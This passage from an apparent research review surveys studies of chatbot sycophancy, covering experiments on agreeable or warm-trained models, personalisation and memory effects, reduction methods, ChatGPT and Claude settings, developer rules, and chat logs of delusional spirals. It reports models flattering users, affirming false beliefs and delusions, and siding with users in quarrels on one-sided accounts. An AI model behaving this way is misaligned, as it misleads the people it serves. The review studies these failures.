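The opposite happened. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choice of people leaning towards a high answer and that of people leaning towards a low one. Among people who had no conversation, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the ordinary version lowered the high group's average by 0.113 and raised the low group's by 0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.22, or roughly a fifth.

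This is one of the few results here that compare using an AI with not using one, so it comes closest to showing what people gain or lose by consulting one. The two groups moved closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change in any one task was often too small to be certain of. Only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant move apart. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push the groups further apart.

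Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and the two groups' choices ended up about as far apart as if nobody had talked to an AI. So the additional agreement removed the conversation's moderating effect without making people more extreme than they would have been on their own.

Choices probably converged because the AI gave people information. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary version improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when the AI raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. Longer conversations and more questions from the AI made no apparent difference. There was also no sign that flattery made criticism easier to accept.

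Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people also learn to discount sycophancy. Someone who knows that a friend praises every business plan will ignore the praise but pay attention when the friend hesitates. Extra sycophancy would then mislead people only because it exceeded what they were used to. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than those who used it less. But frequent users may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that practice made them better at discounting sycophancy.

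Convergence isn't always an improvement, either. Someone who planned to give a stranger most of her money, then gave less after chatting with an AI, hasn't corrected a mistake. For decisions like that, the result shows only that a sycophantic AI doesn't necessarily keep people from changing their minds.

### No demand for more

After each conversation, people rated how useful and enjoyable it had been and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. The researchers acted on this choice for a small number of randomly chosen participants, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

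People rated the extra-sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These results are good evidence that people weren't eager for more sycophancy, but the effects are tiny, so they are only weak evidence that people disliked it.

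The result is compatible with the choice study, in which most people picked agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one, so people may like a certain amount of agreement without wanting more. Raters in Yu and Rau's study and students in Song and colleagues' study also trusted moderately agreeable replies more than the most agreeable ones.

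Companies don't seem to be making their models more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Astra. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, so the tendency isn't confined to the older models that Cheng and colleagues tested. But sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024, and all of the models were less sycophantic than the version with extra instructions.

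### Why the results differ

The table sets out what the main results compared. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the middle column.

| Subject | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A real quarrel, one conversation | Agreeing or disapproving chatbot | Agreement left people surer they were right and less willing to make up |
| A conflict, one conversation | Agreeing or neutral chatbot | No difference in blame or perspective-taking |
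| Personal advice, three weeks | Agreeing or neutral chatbot | Agreement left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives |
| Economic decisions, about three minutes each | Ordinary sycophantic chatbot or none | Opposed choices moved closer together |
| Economic decisions, about three minutes each | Extra-sycophantic chatbot or none | No significant difference |

The same agreeing chatbot could be harmful compared with a disapproving one, harmless compared with a neutral one and useful compared with no chatbot. For example, a woman whose sister isn't speaking to her might be less willing to call her sister after talking to an agreeable assistant than after talking to a critical one, but more willing than if she had spent the evening brooding alone. No experiment has included all of these comparisons for a real quarrel.

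The subject probably matters too. An AI can explain how tax brackets work, which helps people whichever way they were leaning. If convergence depends on such information, there should be less of it in private disputes, because an AI can't explain, for example, why someone's sister has stopped speaking to them. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, which counts somewhat against this. But their moral tasks involved things like sharing a few dollars with a stranger or paying for a carbon offset, not long-running personal conflicts.

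Even in impersonal tasks, AI use may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation. Conlon and Schwardmann cite evidence of this from Batista and Griffiths (2026), who used a classic puzzle about guessing a rule.

Researchers' instructions to flatter people may explain the harmful results in the political and economic experiments, where the ordinary chatbots did little harm and the exaggerated versions did more. This explanation fits the experiments on quarrels less well. The affirming chatbot in those experiments also had instructions, but it endorsed users' behaviour about as often as the leading commercial models do, while the disapproving chatbot was unusual.

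The length of exposure may matter less than one would expect. The shift away from friends and family as advisers appeared early in the three-week study, and the economic results were similar in a participant's first five tasks and last five. But sycophancy might still have effects that take longer to appear or that these studies didn't measure. For example, the three-week study had no follow-up months later on whether participants had gone through with ending a friendship.

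### What this means for letting users choose

These experiments give some support for letting users choose how agreeable an assistant is. Preferences varied, and at least a fifth of people in the choice study wanted the challenging version to continue, so a single default wouldn't suit everyone. There was also no sign that users would keep turning agreement up if they could.

The argument against relying on users' choices is that many people chose agreement because they felt understood, even though they didn't find the advice more useful. A user may be happy to stay with something that has stopped helping her, as the heroin patients in Linehan's validation therapy were.

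Users also can't choose well unless they notice what they are getting. A user who thinks an affirming chatbot is objective has no reason to look for a setting that would make it less affirming. She might choose differently if a label said that the assistant would usually take her side, but the labels in the choice study were only letters. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether such descriptions, or warnings about the consequences, would change people's preferences.

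It may help if a chatbot makes people feel understood without telling them they are right. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an ongoing MIT experiment that varies both "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance, and "numerical" sycophancy, which is shifting a factual answer towards what the user believes. One of the researchers' ideas is to give a nervous new employee more encouragement and an experienced manager plain facts. The encouragement would do little harm if both got the same facts, but the experiment has no results yet.

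Researchers don't yet know whether an agreeable chatbot affects people differently when they choose it themselves. In the experiments that measured harm, people were assigned to a chatbot, and the choice study ended once people had chosen. A woman who switches on an agreeable mode knows that it will agree with her, so she may take its opinion of her sister less seriously. Or she may have switched it on because she had already decided to cut her sister off and wanted to hear that she was right.

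## Whether a chatbot's tone can change without changing its answers

A tone setting is safe only if an assistant can sound warmer without becoming more likely to tell users they are right. When researchers trained several models from 2024 to be warm, the models gave more wrong answers, especially to users who sounded sad or had already stated a false belief. It is less clear how much of the increase came from the warmth and how much from the extra training. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had smaller and less predictable effects. Developers can make models less sycophantic, but some methods also make them ignore good evidence.

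### Training five models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested GPT-4o and four open models. (Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the three-week advice study.) They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained each model further on the rewritten replies (fine-tuning). Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer.

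The original and warm versions then answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the subject. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, a relative increase of about 60%.

The Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), describes how a warm model might respond to questions about myths. If a user asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, the model might call it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". If a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, it might invite them to explore the story together.

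The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some described the user's feelings or their relationship with the AI, and others suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
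| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. Users' anger, happiness and closeness to the model didn't significantly change the effect of warmth. The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points seems to apply to the worse combinations of model and message, since these averages are all near or below 10 points.

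The result for sadness is the most worrying for a tone setting, because people may be most likely to want a warm assistant when they are upset.

### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the warm models had got worse at everything. Warm and original models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest warm model scored 8.6 points lower than its original on the knowledge test. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who ran only these standard tests could therefore miss the problem.

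Warm replies were also shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors. But warmth still added 7.0 points to the error rate after adjustment for length.

The most important check on whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors was to train three of the models, including GPT-4o, on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

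This is good evidence that the replies' style mattered, but it may have included more than tone. The researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, and they checked only 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes softened a correction while making it kinder, the models learned to change their stance as well as their tone. The comparison was also less fair for GPT-4o than for the open models, because its cold version was trained at a lower learning rate, so each training step changed it less.

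### Training with no change of tone

A cold rewrite is not quite a neutral comparison either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on old ChatGPT conversations adds 5 points to a model's error rate, while learning to be direct removes 5. The cold model's error rate would stay the same, and readers could wrongly blame warmth for the 5 points that the conversations added to the warm model's.

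Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, therefore fine-tuned three open models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies, as a control, or warm rewrites. Training on the original replies harmed the models about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Across the three factual question sets that both studies used, accuracy fell by an average of about 6 points with either kind of reply.

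On those figures, warmth added nothing. But at least two of the three models were much smaller than the ones Ibrahim and colleagues used for their cold control, and small models may be easier to damage. Two of the three question sets were also multiple-choice, which leaves a model less room to soften an answer or go along with the user. The study's main sycophancy test could hardly have detected an increase in sycophancy, because all three models gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time before any training.

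Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set that more closely resembled the tests. After uniformly warm training on this set, accuracy on common misconceptions fell by at most 2 points. But the three models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of whether pressure makes models contradict the answers they otherwise give. When the researchers matched the tone to the task, for example with firm replies to sycophantic prompts and warm ones for emotional support, two models lost 8 and 6 points on the pressure test and the third gained 20. The pressure test had only 125 items, and the matched training taught firmness as well as a varied tone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of warmth.

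Fine-tuning can harm a model whatever its tone, but given the cold models' results, this probably doesn't explain all the errors in larger models. Together, the two studies are stronger evidence that warm training makes models defer to users than that it makes them lose factual knowledge.

### Asking for warmth instead of training for it

Many tone settings may work through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this approach by giving three of the original models the same instructions GPT-4o had used to write the warm replies. Accuracy still fell sometimes, but the losses were generally smaller than after training and varied more between models and tasks. The largest were 14 points for a Qwen model and 12 for a Llama model, both when the user had stated a false belief.

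Shi and colleagues found that a prompt could raise a model's score on one task and lower it on another. Asking GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply lowered its general knowledge score from 73% to 62%. The same prompt raised a small Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it reason, but halved its medical reasoning score. A company can't assume that a warm prompt that was safe in one model will be safe in another.

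A prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts worked better. It produced the best general knowledge score of the eight prompts tested, with almost no loss in mathematics. This is close to what a good therapist does with the woman whose sister has gone silent. But her message mixes a painful feeling with a doubtful claim, so a model would have to be both warm and direct in one reply, which the general knowledge and mathematics questions didn't test.

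Some products give an assistant a whole character. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small open models playing 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. The models responded to opinions that ended with a phrase like "Don't you agree?" In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more.

The same nine models were less sycophantic on average when playing a character than when answering as an ordinary assistant. One Llama model's sycophancy score fell from 0.36 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. So an agreeable character may agree more than a grumpy one but still less than the default. The score measures only agreement, and some of the opinions may have been reasonable.

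### What happens when a model knows the user

An assistant's replies can change as it gets more information about the user, even if nobody changes the tone setting. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented descriptions of a user, including age, job and personality. Another model then compared each personalised reply with one written without the description. If personalisation made no difference, the personalised reply would score higher about half the time.

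When people asked for personal advice, the personalised reply was more validating in 66% of comparisons. But it was more accepting of how the user framed the problem in only 27%, so the models questioned users more. On Reddit posts where other readers had blamed the poster, personalised replies were again more validating, but no more likely to clear the poster of blame.

In debates, the models had to defend a position, and the user then agreed or disagreed with it. Personalised replies were more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. Users who said "I strongly disagree with your argument" gave the model no reason to reconsider, and neither did their age or job. But in the model that the researchers examined more closely, demographic details alone made replies to disagreement more open in 84% of comparisons. Adding neutral text had no effect.

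Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. As an adviser, it uses the description to diagnose the problem, whereas as a debating partner it uses it to find common ground. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The researchers had cut the advice posts down to a bare question, so the description may just have given the model something to challenge. They had also assigned the debating positions, so moving away from one wasn't necessarily a mistake.

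They also had one model argue with itself for ten rounds. The defender didn't abandon its position significantly more often when it knew who its opponent was. It did give way more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience. In a similar test with advice, such arguments made the model more likely to support what the user wanted at that moment over the user's long-term goal. A user who keeps telling an assistant about past hurts might therefore make it less likely to question their account, without offering any new evidence about the current dispute.

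### Long conversations and memory

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real people's conversations instead of invented descriptions. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each. Five models then judged ten everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the poster. Each model answered with no background, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

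The table shows how often the models failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | No background | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

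The memory profile probably had more effect than the conversations it summarised because only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. The models may have taken "personalise" to mean "take this person's side". Kelley and Riedl gave models a description of the user without saying how to use it, which could also explain why they found no change in blame.

The length of the conversation may matter as well. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' conversations with unrelated ones, Gemini still excused users 9 percentage points more often than with no background, and Llama 15 percentage points more often. So most of Gemini's 12-point increase with real conversations may have had nothing to do with the student.

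The researchers also asked two of the models to explain political issues. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model had correctly guessed them. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports that the team suggested developers let users limit personalisation in long conversations. GPT 5.1's result suggests that developers can also prevent the problem in the model itself, at least for conflicts like these.

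### Getting a model to agree less

Users can reduce sycophancy by asking questions instead of making statements. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote 40 questions on debatable subjects and turned each into matching statements. The models' replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while their replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for it. Sycophancy rose further when users said they believed the claim, and slightly further again when they said they were convinced of it.

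The researchers then compared three ways to make the models less sycophantic when users made statements, and all three worked better than doing nothing. The most effective was to have one model turn the statement into a question and another answer the question without seeing the original statement. Having a single model do both steps came second, and telling the model not to be sycophantic came third.

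If the woman with the silent sister writes "I'm convinced my sister despises me", a model could rephrase this as "Does my sister despise me?" and answer that question. The model would have less of an opinion to agree with, but it might also miss how certain she is, which a good reply should probably address. The questions in the experiment had no clear answers, so the scores show that the models agreed and flattered less, but not that their answers were more accurate.

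A more specific instruction may work better than "don't be sycophantic". *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to tempt them into agreement. Telling them to put truth before agreement and to challenge false premises cut average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. A longer procedure, which made the model check the facts and choose a stance before it answered, cut it only to 1.42. The short instruction helped most when users demanded praise for their intelligence. But one of the Gemini models also scored the responses, and the five people who checked its scores were the author, three relatives and one other person the author knew.

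Honesty may be harder to maintain in a long conversation. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested recent models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5, in conversations with simulated users who had delusional beliefs. Telling a model to be honest on the fourth turn made it push back, but within a few turns it was affirming the delusion again. It could criticise the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so lack of knowledge wasn't the cause. Luthra suspects that the model was following the example of its own earlier replies. The study was small, and an instruction that stays in the system prompt from the start might stay effective for longer than a single reminder.

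Developers can also train models to resist pressure. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the training reward into five parts, including resistance to pressure and factual correctness. On one test, this reduced by up to 17 points the models' tendency to adopt an answer the user hinted at.

### Models that stop listening

A model that disagreed with everything would do well on many tests of sycophancy. Keough, for example, used only prompts meant to draw the model into agreement, so the results can't show whether the instruction also led it to dispute true statements.

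*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small open models could keep a correct answer when a user challenged it and still correct a wrong one when given evidence. If a model first answered correctly, the researchers had a user suggest a wrong answer and ask whether it was sure. If it first answered wrongly, they showed it a note with evidence for the right answer.

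Before any extra training, one Llama model abandoned 71% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 61% of its wrong ones when it was given evidence. The researchers then trained the models to hold firm. On a fact-checking test, the Llama model gave way 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often, so it had not become better at telling pressure from evidence.

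Training to resist pressure worked in 12 combinations of model and test, but in 9 of them the model also became worse at using at least one form of evidence. One of the four models, Qwen, gave way to pressure more after the training. Training the models to resist pressure and use evidence at the same time helped, but still failed to improve both skills in 7 of 16 combinations. Many of the same components were active when models changed their answers under pressure and when they changed them in response to evidence, which may be why it is hard to suppress one kind of change and keep the other.

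These were small models, and the researchers changed them through training, so a user who switches a large assistant to a combative mode may not get the same result, though the risk is similar. To test such a mode properly, researchers would have to give it both true and false statements, and both good evidence and pressure without evidence, then count how often it wrongly agrees and how often it wrongly disagrees.

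Tests would also have to include evidence that comes from the user. Ma and colleagues found that all four models were less likely to correct a mistake when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion. In a private dispute, the user is usually the only source. If a woman in such a dispute writes back that her sister has been in hospital for three weeks, an assistant that has been arguing with her should believe her and change its answer.

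## What current assistants let users adjust, and how they behave in use

Researchers built most of the warm, agreeable and opposing chatbots in those experiments, and the settings in commercial assistants are milder. ChatGPT's menus mainly change tone, and a user who wants an assistant to argue usually has to ask for it in writing. Developers tell their models not to flatter people, but OpenAI has treated this as a default that users can override. Claude was sycophantic in about one in eleven real conversations where people asked for personal guidance, and in a quarter of those about relationships. Chatbots behaved much worse in the chat logs of a few people who became deluded, but we can't tell from these logs how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it.

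### ChatGPT's menus

ChatGPT users can choose a personality and adjust individual characteristics. According to OpenAI's personality guide, the alternatives to the default are Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The characteristics include warmth and enthusiasm, which users can set to More, Default or Less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates the warmth and enthusiasm controls to December 2025, about a month after OpenAI added the Professional, Candid and Quirky personalities.

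OpenAI presents ChatGPT's personalities and characteristics as controls over tone. It says that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows, and *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes characteristics as a way to "adjust the vibe".

The guide to personalities gives sample replies to a user whose message was read an hour ago without a response, and who asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The Efficient reply is "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly reply says "Probably", and adds that overthinking isn't a moral failing. The Cynical reply accuses the user's brain of inventing "a whole season's worth of plot twists". The tone varies a lot, but every reply suggests that an hour's silence means little.

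A tone setting should work like this, but the example is an easy one. The user already suspects that they are overthinking, so a flattering model and an honest one would give the same answer. The user also asked a question, and Dubois and colleagues found almost no sycophancy in replies to questions. A harder test would be a message like "They've read it and they're ignoring me on purpose." OpenAI also chose the examples itself, and its guide gives no error rates for the different personalities. Those rates would be useful because Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm sometimes made models less accurate.

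OpenAI's own examples differ in more than tone. When a user asks for job interview tips, the warmer ChatGPT offers encouragement ("You've got this") and recommends preparing a few stories, practising aloud and showing curiosity about the team. The less warm version leaves out the encouragement but adds researching the company and confirming the logistics. The difference is trivial here, but a user who turned up the warmth wouldn't know that some advice was missing.

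Some of the personalities are also supposed to differ in content. Candid is meant to point out risks and gaps in a plan, and Friendly is meant to bring out trade-offs. If a user gets a warning about a risk with Candid but not with Quirky, the setting has changed the advice as well as the wording. The table includes the main equivalents in other assistants.

| Control | What it changes |
|---|---|
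| ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm | Tone, by design |
| ChatGPT's Professional, Friendly, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical | Mainly tone |
| ChatGPT's Candid | Tone, and perhaps how often it questions a plan |
| Claude's preset writing styles, such as Formal and Concise | Tone and length |
| Grok's "unhinged" voice | Tone |
| Written instructions in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | Tone, stance or both, depending on what the user writes |

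Anthropic introduced Claude's styles in 2024. Grok's "unhinged" voice, which xAI launched in February 2025, shouts at users and insults them. It has the most combative manner of these presets, but it doesn't necessarily disagree with users more.

### Asking for an argument

Users who want a different stance from an assistant mostly rely on written instructions, which ChatGPT can apply to every conversation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes many ways users try to get more criticism, based on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT.

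One user running a startup with ChatGPT's help found that it approved every suggestion, even deliberately bad ones proposed as a test. The user then instructed it to challenge faulty reasoning and correct factual errors gently, and reported that it began to push back. Other users ask what they are overlooking, or remove from their questions any hint of the answer they want. One person found that asking whether bananas had made them ill produced alarming replies, while asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas produced balanced ones.

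These workarounds require a user to notice the problem first. They may also have drawbacks. Some users thought customising ChatGPT made it less intelligent. Users also can't always tell whether an instruction has worked. The startup founder's test used only bad ideas, so it couldn't show whether the model would now criticise good ones too.

OpenAI says that saved memories and custom instructions may override the style of the personality a user picks from the menu. A user who picked Candid months ago may therefore now get a different style, depending on what ChatGPT has saved about them.

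### What the developers hold fixed

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company's models should behave, aims to give users as much freedom to customise the assistant as is safe and feasible. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which rules users can change.

Users and developers can't override the hard rules, which are mostly about catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law. Most other rules are defaults. A model can adjust its tone without being asked, for example by becoming more casual with a casual user. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults, which a user can override only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI doesn't want a model's account of the facts to change with the mood of a conversation. If a user asks for a "roast", the model should generally provide one, even though its defaults discourage abuse.

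Avoiding sycophancy is also a default that users can override. Under OpenAI's written rules, ChatGPT shouldn't call the silence contempt just because the woman with the silent sister is upset, but it might if she wrote, "Take my side whatever the facts are." OpenAI accepts this partly because an explicit instruction makes the change visible. The woman would know that she had asked for a biased answer, though if she had saved the instruction, she might not remember it three weeks later.

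OpenAI also promises not to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through its own instructions to the model. It says it doesn't intend to optimise replies for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users.

A written rule against sycophancy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules of the February 2025 Model Spec. Two months later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. OpenAI later admitted that it had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and said it would start treating such problems as a reason to delay a release. It now publishes a set of tests based on the Model Spec and says that its models don't yet follow the document fully.

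In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This matters for advice, because a user who asks "How do I cut off a sister who despises me?" is assuming that the sister despises them, which is the claim that most needs questioning. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, describes a larger revision on 29 October. It reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, removed most of the detailed guidance on style and adjusted some defaults. What users can override may therefore have changed since OpenAI explained it in March.

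On the same day, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for signed-out users and people on its free and cheapest plans. It didn't change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Two people with the same settings could therefore get different amounts of flattery depending on what they paid.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets users make Claude less polite but not less honest. Users can ask for blunt or harsh feedback and for crude language. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. But Claude is supposed to avoid even white lies. This rule applies only to sincere statements, so Claude can argue a side it doesn't believe if a user asks it to as an exercise, because both understand that it isn't giving its own view.

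Age also affects what users can change. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17, and OpenAI classes these among its hard rules.

### What the law covers

The chatbot laws that several American states passed in 2025 are mainly about suicide, disclosure and unlicensed therapy. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring the user to a crisis service. The companies must also make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. New York requires a similar procedure and regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI.

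None of these three laws forbids a chatbot from agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. A chatbot could agree with a man who wrongly believes his neighbours are spying on him and still comply with the New York rules, as long as it reminded him every three hours that it is an AI and he never mentioned harming himself.

Officials and lawyers have started to address chatbots' agreement with users more directly. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, describe how 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A month earlier, two legal groups had filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, whose allegations included addiction, delusions and suicide. A court ruling that held a company liable for encouraging a delusion would probably discourage sycophancy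 more than current disclosure rules do.

### How often Claude goes along with people

The best figures on ordinary use come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and used an AI classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The classifier found about 38,000, of which 76% were about health, careers, relationships or money.

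A second classifier assessed whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It classified Claude as sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so on these figures they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typically, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. Anthropic gives no comparable examples for spirituality, where it is harder to say what a frank answer would be. A user who feels a dead parent is watching over them may not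 be asking Claude to assess the evidence.

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic cites the more frequent pushback as one reason Claude was more sycophantic about relationships, but the effect looks small. If pushback adds 9 percentage points to the sycophancy rate, raising its frequency from 15% to 21% would add only about half a point, while the rate for relationships is 16 points above the overall average. Hearing only one side of a quarrel probably matters more, whether or not the user pushes back.

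It is also unclear how often Claude was wrong to give way. Someone who pushes back may have added a new fact, such as that her sister has told other relatives she wants no further contact with her. A classifier that scores Claude higher for keeping its position could count a reasonable revision as sycophancy. The classifier was a Claude model, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small number of its judgements by hand.

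Anthropic then tried to fix the problem through training. It identified the ways people pushed back when Claude gave in, such as criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and used these patterns to create artificial conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution.

Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This test is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Models showed the same tendency in Luthra's simulated delusional conversations. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on subjects the new training hadn't covered.

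In one of these conversations, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This is a good example of supportive challenge because it reassures the person about the texts without ignoring the anxiety.

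The improvement doesn't prove that the special training worked. Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and says it can't separate their effects. The choice of conversations may also exaggerate the improvement. If a model gives in half the time, conversations picked because it gave in will include some where it did so by chance, and a second attempt would look better even without any training.

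### People who wanted the validation

A classifier can count an affirming reply as a failure even when the person who received it was grateful. Noshin and colleagues found many grateful users on Reddit. Some said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse, cope with self-criticism or get through an autistic meltdown, and a few credited it with saving their lives. One user, who worked in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people that seeking support had taken courage, which is validation in the clinical sense.

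Other cases are harder to classify. Users argued about an article describing a woman who found ChatGPT helpful during her divorce even though it never challenged her. One said that validation was evidently what she needed. That may be true, but ChatGPT could have made her feel better while also encouraging her to see the divorce unfairly, and the users knew about her only from the article.

Agreement had also hurt some people on the forum. One had been convinced that a project would succeed, then learned that ChatGPT tended to please people and lost all motivation to continue. Another, who had health anxiety, complained that ChatGPT supplied statistics about illnesses on request and offered to find more, which kept the anxiety going. The statistics may have been accurate, as reassurance in OCD often is, so a setting that made the chatbot more argumentative might not help.

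Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% expressed negative ones. These figures are very weak evidence of how users in general feel. The researchers searched for posts using 73 keywords and counted emotional words from a standard list, so a sarcastic "I love how it calls everything brilliant" could count as praise. People who post about a chatbot also tend to have strong feelings about it.

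Users' memories of how an assistant behaved may also be unreliable. One user recalled that GPT-4o had been objective in April and became too agreeable after May, but OpenAI released and withdrew its notoriously flattering version in late April 2025.

### Logs of delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues studied much more serious cases. They obtained the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. Many of these people came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. One user tried to found a church after long discussions about drugs and physics. Another believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

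The researchers defined 28 labels for what users and chatbots said, then used a Gemini model to apply them to every message. In a sample of 560 judgements, the model's output matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The labels varied widely in reliability, so small differences between them mean little.

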